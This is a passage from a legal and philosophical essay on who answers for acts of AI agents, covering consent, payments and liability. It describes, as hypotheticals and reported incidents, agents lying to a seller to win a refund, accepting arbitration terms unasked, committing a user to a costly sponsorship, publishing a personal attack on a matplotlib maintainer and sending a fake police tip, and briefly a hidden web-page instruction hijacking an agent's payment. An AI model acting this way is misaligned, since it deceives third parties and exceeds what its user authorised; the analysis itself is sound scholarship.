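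Dana also gave no immediate command in any of her four cases, so a court would first have to decide what task she had given the agent, and then whether the agent was acting within that task.

Passing the test doesn't settle who made the false accusation. The agent contacted the marketplace to get Dana's money back, and the provider had no project of its own there. On Wu's view, the provider would presumptively share Dana's permission to use her account. That seems to answer a charge of hacking, since the marketplace allows customers to log in and ask for refunds. But this permission doesn't mean that Dana told the lie, just as a customer's right to enter a shop doesn't make her responsible for everything her companion says inside.

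### Companies and the output of their own AI

Other rulings have attributed an AI system's output to the company that offers it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. This was wrong, as another page of the website explained, and Air Canada refused to pay.

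Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it had to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a customer can't know that one part of an airline's website is less reliable than another.

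In June 2026, a German court likewise attributed AI summaries in Google's search results to Google. Unlike a list of links, a summary is new text that Google's system writes. The person searching only asks the question, so it would be strange to treat a false statement in the summary as hers.

These rulings are compatible with *Perplexity*, in which the company that supplied the AI was not the one who acted, because the courts were asking about different acts. The Ninth Circuit asked who had entered a computer, under a criminal statute it had reason to read narrowly. The tribunal in *Moffatt* asked whether a business had taken enough care over what it told a customer. In both cases, no one could shift responsibility to the software because it wasn't a person, so the decision-makers looked for a person or company behind it.

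The products also had different roles. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer customers on its behalf, while Perplexity supplied the Assistant for customers to use on other companies' websites. In Wu's terms, the chatbot was on the airline's errand and the Assistant was on the shopper's. Different parties can also be responsible for different acts of the same product. If Comet's Assistant falsely told a user that a shop accepted returns, the user might still be the one who accessed the shop's website, but Perplexity might be liable for the false information. The Ninth Circuit left this possibility open by declining to rule on tort claims.

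Anscombe pointed out that an act can have several descriptions. "Entering the marketplace's website", "asking for a refund" and "accusing the seller" may all describe what Dana's agent did in a few seconds. A court that attributes the entry to Dana hasn't decided whether the request and the accusation are also hers, and different legal rules may apply to each.

The seller could also use *Moffatt* against Dana. Her agent made a false statement to the seller in her name, much as Air Canada's chatbot did to Moffatt in the airline's name, and she had put the agent to work. On this comparison, she can't avoid liability by treating the software as a separate person. But Air Canada was a business giving customers information they could be expected to rely on, and it could have tested its chatbot against its own published policy. Dana bought a finished product from a provider that knew far more about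 how it behaved, and she had no similar way to check what it would tell a seller.

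## Whether an AI agent can consent for its user

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, nobody doubted that the customers had let Comet's Assistant use their accounts. Dana's agent went further and consented on her behalf when it accepted the website's terms of use. She learned only afterwards that any dispute with the website would go to a private arbitrator.

Consent is a power to change what other people may do to us. Cutting someone open is normally a serious assault, but a surgeon may do it if the patient agrees. The philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this the "moral magic" of consent. A promise creates a duty for the person who makes it, whereas consent frees someone else from a duty. Accepting terms of use usually does both. Dana promises to follow the website's rules, and she permits the company to do things, perhaps with her data, that it would otherwise have no right to do.

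Consent normally has this effect only under four conditions. The person must be competent, meaning able to understand and weigh the decision. She must have the information that matters to it and agree voluntarily, without force or manipulation. She must also express her will in a way others can recognise, though philosophers disagree about this last condition. Hurd and Larry Alexander treat consent as a state of mind, so words and signatures are only evidence of it. On that view, Dana didn't consent to arbitration, because she had nothing in mind about it. Tom Dougherty argues that consent requires communication. Her agent's click might then count, but only if she had authorised the agent to communicate this for her.

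In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish a person's own authorisation of something from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. A patient who signs a hospital form without reading it may have satisfied the hospital's rules without authorising the treatment. Similarly, when an AI agent clicks "I agree" for its user, the click may satisfy the rules for consent without the user having authorised what was agreed to.

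### Three separate consents

Dana consented to the agent acting for her when she set it up. She was competent and nobody forced her, but it is unclear how much she knew. In *The Interposition Problem*, a contribution to a European Commission discussion site, Valente (2026) argues that telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't meaningfully inform them if they don't know that the AI can send emails without their approval. Dana knew that her agent could do this, but she may never have considered that it could also accept contracts. People can consent without foreseeing every detail, as patients do when they agree to an operation without knowing how many stitches they will get. But they need to know roughly what kind of thing they are permitting, and "routine matters" is vague about that.

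The agent's acceptance of the terms was a different consent, given in Dana's name. A human assistant accepting them for her could have read the arbitration clause and warned her. Her agent processed the same text, but it is unclear whether this informed anyone. Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) reports that some participants at a 2025 symposium thought AI agents might analyse dense disclosures better than consumers do, while others worried about disclosures that reach only the software. Both could be right, because an agent may well read all forty pages of a document that Dana would have skipped, but this helps her only if it tells her about the clause or knows that she would object.

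The people and companies an AI agent deals with have to consent too. Thomsons, an Australian law firm, points out that they may reasonably take the agent for a person with authority to act. Suppose Dana's colleague replies to her email and confides that he is ill and may be late with his own part. He has agreed to tell Dana, but not to let a company's software store the news and use it to plan her week. A website can also refuse to deal with software, as Amazon does.

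### Contracts that nobody read

In the United States, the main statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or answers transactions without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, as reproduced in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The drafters reasoned that people can supply the intention a contract needs by programming and using the machine.

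Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, therefore call it well settled that AI agents can form contracts for their users. But section 14 provides only that a contract "may" be formed this way. It removes the objection that nobody was aware of the agreement and leaves other objections to ordinary contract law. In disputes about online terms, American courts usually ask whether the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms and whether the user clearly signalled agreement. They developed this test for human readers, and judges have compared font sizes and link colours. Software that reads a page's underlying code can read pale grey text as easily as any other, so a website could hide a clause from people while disclosing it to their agents.

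The Act also lets people undo some mistaken orders. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from a company's software can undo the order only if the software gave her no chance to correct the error, she acts promptly and she hasn't benefited. This rule covers only human errors, so if Dana's own agent mistakenly orders 1,000, she has to rely on the general law of mistake, which is harder to use.

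She could still argue that giving up the right to go to court requires more specific permission than she gave. The US Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017). A woman with power of attorney for her mother had signed an arbitration agreement when her mother moved into a nursing home. After the mother died, her estate sued the home. Kentucky's highest court refused to enforce the agreement because the power of attorney didn't expressly mention giving up a jury trial. The Supreme Court reversed because federal law doesn't let states make arbitration agreements harder to form than other contracts.

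Dana therefore can't rely on a special rule for arbitration. But the daughter's document gave her power over practically all her mother's affairs, whereas Dana's agent had one sentence about routine matters. Clicking "I agree" is about as routine as anything people do online, which counts against Dana, though most people wouldn't call giving up the right to go to court routine. A consumer in the European Union would have a better case, because EU law lists some compulsory arbitration clauses among the terms that may be unfair.

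### Unexpected acts and the UN model law

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a template that countries can enact, called the Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with an official guide. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they haven't, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide's factors for identifying that person include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Dana's provider controls a good deal, but she put the agent to work and benefits from it, so she is probably the user. It doesn't matter that she was unaware of the particular act or that the outcome surprised her.

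Article 7 only rules out treating the act as the software's own, and it leaves liability to other rules. UNCITRAL avoided calling the output of automated systems a "decision" so as not to imply that the systems have a will of their own.

Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated act if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If Dana's agent paid $60,000 for an economy seat, she could probably use this rule, because any airline should realise that something has gone wrong. The rule would help her little with the terms of use, because anyone who lets an agent use websites can expect it to accept their terms, and the company had no sign that Dana expected otherwise.

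### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The best-known judgment on mistakes in automated contracts is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's prices, so few offers remained. The exchange's system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ether lacked enough collateral, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

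That price came from B2C2's software. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of it, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ether in case the market emptied. This was roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 Ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake. The majority thought they had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Even if this was the sort of mistake that could void the contract, Quoine had to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. But B2C2's people didn't know about the trades until afterwards. The majority therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made, and would also have counted anything the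 person running the program learned in between. It asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and meaning to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so B2C2 won on the contract claim.

The majority refused to consider what the traders would have agreed to if they had met face to face just before the trades, because the traders had chosen to let programs trade for them and hadn't kept a right to review the results. This fits the earlier conclusion that predicting a choice is different from making one. If an imagined agreement can't create a contract, it is hard to see why an imagined refusal should undo one. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, replied that any human trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning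 about a "major" database breakdown. Mance would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since the mistake was easy to reverse and no one else had relied on them. His view is more attractive in Dana's case, because it depends on what people do once they find out, and she found out about everything late.

The majority's test is also difficult to apply to Dana's agent. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and its programmer had chosen that output. Suppose an airline offers a $600 ticket for $6 by mistake, and Dana's agent buys ten while she is asleep. The engineers who trained the model never thought about this airline. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in such cases. If nobody's does, people could use AI agents to exploit other people's mistakes and then truthfully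 say they knew nothing. It would be better to ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have realised, much as a court could judge the agent's authority by what a reasonable assistant would have believed.

### Consent to the use of personal data

The click that binds Dana to a contract may not count as consent to the use of her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Companies must keep requests for consent separate from their other terms, and people can withdraw their consent at any time.

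The EU's Court of Justice has applied this strictly. In *Planet49* (2019), it held that a box the website had already ticked wasn't valid consent to cookies, since a user might leave it ticked without reading it. In *Orange Romania* (2020), a phone company's staff had ticked the box in customers' contracts that let the company keep copies of their identity documents. The court held that these ticks didn't prove the customers had agreed. Dana's agent works for her, not the company, so the comparison isn't perfect, but its tick is equally poor evidence of what she wanted.

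More precise instructions could change this. Under the GDPR's preamble, people can consent by choosing technical settings. If Dana had told her agent to accept cookies that count visitors on news sites and to refuse all others, its clicks would carry out a choice she had already made. An instruction to take care of routine matters contains no such choice. The GDPR also has no general rule that lets one adult consent through another.

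Contract law differs for a good reason. A seller who ships goods needs to rely on the order, and it would be unfair if buyers could get out of the contract by proving they hadn't been paying attention. A company that wants to build a profile of Dana has much less to lose if it has to ask her directly.

### When a payment is unauthorized

The same question arises with payments. If Dana's card is a debit card, Regulation E, a federal rule on electronic transfers, limits her loss from an unauthorized payment to $50 if she reports it within two days of discovering it. The limit is $500 if she takes longer but reports it within 60 days. The bank has to prove that she authorized the payment.

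BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official guidance, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

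An AI agent doesn't fit this wording, because a "person" in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* is a human being or an organization. But Dana seems to lose however a court describes the $600 payment:

- If the agent is her tool, she made the payment herself.
- If the provider made the payment through its software, she had given the provider her card details, so the exception applies.
- If nobody made the payment, no other person initiated it, and it falls outside the definition.

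This supports Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), in which the law firm calls it largely settled that users who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible to their bank for the results. Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) disagrees, arguing that Regulation E gives no clear framework for such disputes. The think tank is more convincing about hijacked agents than about agents that choose badly. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction on a web page and the agent sends him $600. The guidance treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone obtained the card or code by fraud and then used it, but this criminal only tricked the software that had the card. A court could reasonably extend the protection to Dana, but she can't count on it.

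Regulation Z normally limits a credit cardholder's loss to $50. The limit doesn't apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether an AI agent can have any of these. The card networks' own rules are more generous than federal law, but they also cover unauthorized payments, so a dispute about an agent could still depend on whether it had authority.

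Regulators have done little to answer this question. The bankers reported in January 2026 that federal agencies had issued no specific guidance on payments by AI agents. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells tools for payment disputes, still found no such guidance from the CFPB in November. It also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents and warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

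Regulation E is therefore stricter on Dana than agency law. If she had told her agent to spend no more than $400, it would have had no actual authority to buy the ticket, but she still couldn't recover the money from her bank as an unauthorized payment. The rule makes sense for a card lent to a brother, because the cardholder knows her brother and the bank can't see what they agreed, but it makes less sense for software whose provider can replace the model overnight. The rule also settles only whether Dana or the bank bears the loss, so she might have to bear the full $600 loss and still have a good argument that she never agreed to fly.

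### Consents that nobody else can give

Some decisions are so personal that no representative can make them. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, other people can make many decisions for an adult who can't decide for herself, including selling her house. But the Act lets nobody consent to marriage or sex on her behalf, or vote for her in a public election.

People can sometimes send someone else to deliver such a decision. Montana lets some couples marry by sending two stand-ins to the ceremony, and British voters can appoint a proxy to cast their ballot. But the couple have already chosen each other, and the voter is supposed to tell the proxy which candidate to vote for. German law has separate words for a messenger, who passes on a decision, and a representative, who makes one. An AI agent could in principle be a messenger in these cases without being a representative.

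The reasons against letting an agent decide differ from case to case. Consent to sex must continue throughout, and a person can withdraw it at any moment, so neither a representative's consent nor earlier permission can replace the person's willingness at the time. A marriage is supposed to be the couple's own commitment, which it would hardly be if someone else chose the spouse. Elections give each citizen an equal say, but if a million people let the same model decide their votes, its provider could have more influence than any party. Shareholders, by contrast, routinely let proxies decide how to vote, because those votes mainly protect an investment.

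Patients can partly delegate medical consent. A patient can tell her doctor to do whatever seems best, as long as she can take the decision back. She can also appoint someone to decide if she becomes unable to. In England, the appointee must be an adult human being and can make health decisions only once the patient has lost the capacity to make them. The appointee's decision is then the best substitute for a choice the patient can no longer make.

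Valente proposes that EU law should specify a "non-delegable core" of acts that AI agents may never perform alone, even with the user's consent. It would cover acts that are irreversible and express who a person is, such as ending an important relationship. That is a sensible starting point, but the proposed list also includes all binding contractual commitments, even buying a train ticket. It would forbid much of what people want agents for, and it would be odd to stop Dana from delegating to software what she may leave to a travel agent. She should also be able to delegate accepting an arbitration clause, since people routinely let lawyers and brokers do this. The problem in her case was that she hadn't clearly delegated it.

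### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors regularly have to act without asking the patient. If a patient is unconscious, they usually ask her relatives what she would have wanted, but relatives aren't very good at predicting this. In a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler, relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' preferences 68% of the time, mostly in hypothetical scenarios. Annette Rid and Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what a patient wants.

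Critics objected that statistics about other people are the wrong basis for decisions about an individual patient. In 2024, Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded by proposing a personalized predictor, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing and earlier treatment decisions. Dana's agent has two years of her messages, so it already has some of the data such a system would need.

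If a predictor judged patients' wishes more accurately than relatives do, more patients would get the treatment they would have chosen, and fewer families would have to guess. But Dana's emails about deadlines may reveal little about whether she would want to stay on a ventilator, and people's views can change once they are ill. Accuracy is also hard to check, because researchers can compare predictions only with the answers of people who can still give them.

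Even a perfect predictor wouldn't produce consent. It would give better evidence to people who have to decide for someone they can't ask. Suppose a dentist's software predicts with 99% accuracy which patients will agree to an extraction, and he pulls a patient's tooth without asking her. She can complain even if she would have agreed, because she had no chance to ask what it would cost, postpone it, or refuse for no good reason. One patient in a hundred would have refused, and the dentist can find out which one only by asking. Dana had a phone, so her agent could have asked her about the arbitration clause.

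Even if the predictor is so deeply integrated that it counts as part of Dana's mind, in the sense Clark and Chalmers proposed, its predictions still aren't consent. Her brain already predicts what she will consent to. On Monday she may be almost certain that she will agree to an operation on Friday, but the surgeon can't operate on Tuesday on the basis of that belief. If a prediction in her own head isn't consent, the same prediction in a device can't become consent by counting as part of her mind.

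A defender could imagine a device that does more than predict. If a stroke damaged the part of Dana's brain she uses to weigh decisions, and an implant took over that work, the implant could be part of how she makes up her mind. A doctor would have good reason to accept her answer, but would still have to ask her, and the implant would only help her reply.

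## Who answers for harm the agent causes

Dana can at least argue that she never agreed to the ticket or the arbitration clause, but the seller in her fourth case never agreed to anything and has lost money because of a false accusation. Suppose the refund was $80 and the marketplace also lowered the seller's rating, so the seller lost several sales over the following month.

The $80 refund is easier to settle than the lost sales. In most legal systems, someone who receives money because of another person's mistake has to give it back, even if she did nothing to cause the mistake. Dana still has the undamaged goods, so she has no good reason to keep the refund. The lost sales are harder because she gained nothing from them. Someone would have to pay for them only if that person was at fault or a rule required payment without fault.

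### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know roughly how it will behave and can control it. If a machine goes wrong, the manufacturer answers for it unless the operator ignored the manual, in which case the operator does. Matthias thought this arrangement fails for machines that learn, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the machine will do. It would be unfair to blame either, and the machine isn't a fit target of blame, so nobody is responsible.

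The accusation looks like a clear example. Dana didn't know about it, the engineers who trained the model had never heard of this seller, and the software can't feel ashamed or pay compensation.

Several philosophers reply that the gap is smaller than Matthias thought or doesn't exist. Sven Nyholm argues that machines such as self-driving cars do act, but under human supervision and for goals people set, so the people in charge are responsible. Johannes Himmelreich makes a similar argument about commanders who send out autonomous weapons. Dogs are a more ordinary comparison. If a dog has snapped at people before, its owner is to blame for leaving the gate open even though she can't predict which visitor it will bite, because she only had to foresee that kind of harm.

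The comparison is mostly convincing against Dana's provider. AI companies know that their models sometimes make things up, so a provider can foresee that an agent might do so while asking for a refund, even if it has never heard of this seller. The comparison is less convincing against Dana, because she is more like someone who bought a dog after the breeder assured her that it had never bitten anyone.

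Peter Königs asks why a responsibility gap would be so bad, even if one exists. The question is fair, because compensation doesn't require blame. Nobody is to blame when lightning sets fire to a barn, and the farmer's insurance can still pay for a new one. But the seller has lost more than money, because someone has called them dishonest and an insurance payment wouldn't correct that.

### The moral crumple zone

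Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, worries about the opposite mistake of blaming someone who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, the pilots put the plane into a stall. Many people blamed them, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. The pilots at least had the controls and a few minutes to use them, while Dana had neither.

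Calling the agent part of Dana closes the gap in one sense, because the act is then hers. But this shows at most that the accusation was hers in the way a tic is, which doesn't make her blameworthy. If people blame her anyway because the software is part of her, they put her in the crumple zone. She would be answering for a fault in a model that she couldn't inspect and that the provider might have replaced the night before.

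A defender of the extended mind can still hold the provider responsible, though. Some people have taken a sleeping pill, got up in the night and driven without fully waking. The driving comes from the person's own brain, but if the manufacturer knew about the risk and didn't warn patients, it is to blame for any crash. The same can be said of a provider whose model makes part of Dana's mind dishonest. Hernández-Orallo and Vold are probably right that people would hold a developer less responsible if they saw its product as an extension of the user, but the sleeping pill case shows that this would be bad reasoning. Whether the seller should pay for the harm depends on who could have known about the risk and reduced it, not on where Dana's mind ends.

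### An agent that attacked a stranger

In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The agent wrote the post, which Shambaugh called a "hit piece", after its proposed change to the project's code was rejected. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, relies on Shambaugh's online account of the incident.

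The agent's operator later came forward. The operator had reportedly told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and blog. The prompts were minimal, and the operator didn't read the post before it went up. Operators have an interest in seeming uninvolved, so we should treat these details with some caution. But if they are right, nobody asked for the attack, and the person it harmed had never chosen to deal with the agent.

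The case resembles Dana's, except that Dana bought a finished product, while the operator used a setup like OpenClaw, which people install on their own machines and configure themselves. The operator therefore made many of the choices that Dana's provider made for her, and has more to answer for than she does.

False accusations by AI agents have also come from outside hobbyists' setups. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

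### Yao's three kinds of interaction

Yao thinks courts can handle such cases by looking at how the software's conduct fitted into the user's plan. The idea comes from Bratman's account of planning, which argues that people act together only if their plans fit together in the right way. Suppose two friends are painting a house. Each intends that they paint it together, each one's plan leaves room for the other's part, and each adjusts to what the other does. They also stay committed to finishing the job, and both know all of this about each other.

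Yao doesn't think AI agents meet these conditions. But the agents respond to feedback and break goals into steps, so people tend to treat them as partners and check them less. Yao therefore uses the conditions to find where things went wrong. In Dana's case, the plans stopped fitting together when the software chose to lie, because her plan didn't allow for lying, and she didn't know what the software was doing.

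The framework distinguishes pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift, and divides collaborative planning according to who carries out the plan:

| Interaction | Example | Who answers for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | Someone controls a text editor step by step | Ordinary rules on defective products and missing warnings apply |
| Collaborative planning, carried out by the AI | A user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it | The user is treated like someone who hired an independent contractor, and usually isn't liable for methods she didn't control or knowingly approve; the developer or the company deploying the agent may be |
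| Collaborative planning, carried out by the person | A lawyer files a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT made up | The lawyer has a duty to check, but the developer may share liability if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | A chatbot companion gradually starts encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself | The user isn't liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design |

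Yao's example of an agent choosing the means is a real case, in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He told the organisers he couldn't pay, and in the end he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had asked the agent to get him into Davos, but it chose the sponsorship as the means and never showed him that choice.

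To classify a harmful step, Yao would have courts put four questions to the log, the record of what the user asked for and what the agent did. For the accusation, the answers might be:

- **Did a person set a general goal?** Yes. Dana told the agent to take care of routine matters.
- **Does a chain of ordinary steps lead from that goal to the harm?** Probably. Routine matters include purchases, purchases sometimes lead to refunds, and reporting damage is one way to get a refund.
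- **Was the step within the agent's permissions?** Only partly. It could write to sellers, but nobody had allowed it to make up facts.
- **Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation?** Yes, because it affected a third party and had legal consequences.

On these answers, the accusation was an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, so Dana resembles someone who hired a contractor. The seller would have a claim against the provider for letting the agent make factual accusations without a check. Yao discusses almost exactly this situation. A user who lets an agent send replies by itself hasn't permitted it to invent defamatory claims. The design is defective unless the system gave specific warnings, limited the agent's permissions or checked again before sending a reply. If Dana had received a clear warning about false claims and knowingly carried on, she would bear part of the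 loss.

One could also describe the case as drift. Dana was presumably happy with her undamaged goods, so perhaps the refund was a new goal the software had generated. Under that description, she still wouldn't have to pay, but the seller would no longer need to show that the provider had been careless. Awkwardly, this result depends on how a court describes something as vague as "routine matters".

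A bigger problem with the comparison to contractors is that nobody can sue the software, whereas someone whose wall is damaged by a neighbour's builder can sue the builder. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, reasoning that the developer is like a company that gave a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. That may be good policy, but it goes well beyond the ordinary rule about contractors.

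American agency law also treats false statements more strictly than Yao's comparison suggests. Under section 7.08 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal can be liable for a false or defamatory statement that a legal agent makes with apparent authority, even if the agent isn't an employee. The rule exists because the agent's role makes the statement believable. If a court extended it to software, the seller could point out that a complaint from Dana's own account is even more believable than one from her assistant. The seller might then have a good claim against Dana, even though she didn't choose the lie or know about it.

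Yao's method also depends heavily on logs, which the provider usually controls. Yao argues that courts should treat missing or selective logs as evidence against whoever was responsible for keeping them. Without such a rule, a provider would gain by keeping poor records. Yao acknowledges that the framework still needs testing, because nobody has compared its results with court decisions.

### Treating the software's conduct as intentional

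Fraud normally requires an intention to deceive, so if the software has no intentions and Dana didn't intend to deceive anyone, there seems to have been no fraud. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think this is no longer a problem once we look at what courts use intent for.

Gervais and Nay point out that courts often find intent without examining what anyone actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because the buyer could reasonably take him seriously. Companies don't have minds, yet American courts convict them of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a legal tool that courts use to decide which acts create obligations, how much blame someone deserves, and when people must take extra care. A court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional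 for one of these purposes without deciding that the system has a mind. It would then attribute the conduct to the people or companies behind the system.

They reject the opposite solution of making AI systems legal persons, because existing rules about agents, employees and companies already connect conduct to someone who can answer for it. This is convincing in the refund case, where making Dana's agent a legal person would only give the seller a defendant with no money.

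Treating the accusation as intentional would be reasonable if the aim were to undo the refund. The message contained a false statement that was well suited to getting money, and the seller shouldn't lose out because nobody can prove what a language model intends. Treating the accusation as intentional would be much less reasonable if the aim were to punish Dana, because she would then be guilty of a fraud she neither planned nor knew about. The English court in *Armstrong v Strain* refused to piece a fraud together in a similar way.

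The comparison with companies is also a weak argument for holding Dana liable. A company convicted for an employee's act hired that employee and could train and supervise him. Dana's provider trained the model and can monitor it, so the provider resembles that company more than Dana does. Gervais and Nay give a good reason to hold someone liable even though no human intended the lie, but a court would need a further reason to choose between Dana and the provider.

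### Agents that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that developers should prevent harm by designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when the people they work for order them to break the law. They call agents that would obey such orders "AI henchmen". An employee told to forge a document may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, which limits what a dishonest boss can get done. Obedient AI agents would remove that limit. The paper also proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them any rights.

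Dana gave no illegal order, but the proposal also covers illegal means that an agent chooses by itself. An agent that reliably followed the law wouldn't have made up the damage. Such agents would be a real improvement, given how often the older models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments carried out requests to cheat.

It wouldn't prevent every false accusation, however. If the agent had misread a blurry photograph and concluded that the goods were broken, its claim would have been a mistake rather than fraud, and a law-following agent might well have sent it. Some unfair behaviour is also legal, such as complaining about a small shop until it pays.

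If a law-following agent does commit fraud, the seller still needs someone to sue. The proposal can also help here by setting a standard for the product. If buyers and strangers are entitled to expect that an AI agent won't commit fraud, one that does is defective. The seller could then argue that the provider should pay, without having to prove that anyone had a guilty mind.

### Liability without fault

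The bakery owner whose driver scrapes a parked car is liable under a rule called vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work. In the United States, it generally covers an employee who lies to a customer to make a sale for the shop, but not one who steals the customer's purse for himself. The accusation is more like the sales lie because its purpose was to get Dana her money back. If she is the employer, she is liable, the opposite of Yao's result.

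Dana may not be the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver injured a man. Under the contract, the driver counted as the firm's servant, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. Similarly, Dana told her agent what to do, while the provider largely determined how it would do it. On this reasoning, the provider couldn't avoid the seller's claim just by writing in its terms that the agent works for Dana.

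The best argument for making the provider pay is that it gives the provider an incentive to prevent harm. Suppose users of a service send 10 million refund requests a year, and 1 in 1,000 contains a lie that costs a seller $60, for a total loss of $600,000 a year. If the provider has to cover that loss, it has a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing the lies, and it can look for patterns across all 10 million requests.

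Suppose each user has to pay for her own agent's lies. Someone who makes 10 requests a year can expect one lie every 100 years, at an average cost of 60 cents a year. She has little reason to do anything about it and little chance of noticing a pattern. Even if she noticed one, she couldn't retrain the model. She could switch to a more honest agent, but only if someone published figures that let her compare agents.

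In a 1972 article, Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed putting the loss on whoever is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. When a lie comes from the model, that is usually the provider. But a user who tells her agent to get her money back "whatever it takes" could prevent a lie by choosing different words. If the provider always paid in the end, users would have less reason to be careful, and a user who wanted a dishonest refund could keep her instruction vague and let the agent lie for her.

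A strict liability rule could require the provider to compensate the seller without proof of fault, then let it recover the money from a user who had asked for the lie or knowingly tolerated such lies. Dana would owe nothing for the lost sales unless she had ignored warning signs. The seller can't see her instructions, so it would be a great advantage not to have to find out what had passed between her and the software.

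Providers would probably raise their prices or stop letting agents claim refunds. Users would then lose something useful, but sellers wouldn't have to subsidise it. Some agents have no provider that could pay, which is a harder problem. In the matplotlib case, the operator assembled the agent, and whoever wrote the free software may have earned nothing from it. Making volunteers pay for every misuse could end a lot of useful work, so it would be better to make the operator pay in that case.

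Insurance could pay for harm when the defendant can't. Yao notes that insurers have begun to sell AI liability cover to small businesses. But people with insurance may become less careful, so Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with better safeguards.

### The law in December 2026

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants in civil lawsuits from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the statute took effect on 1 January 2026.

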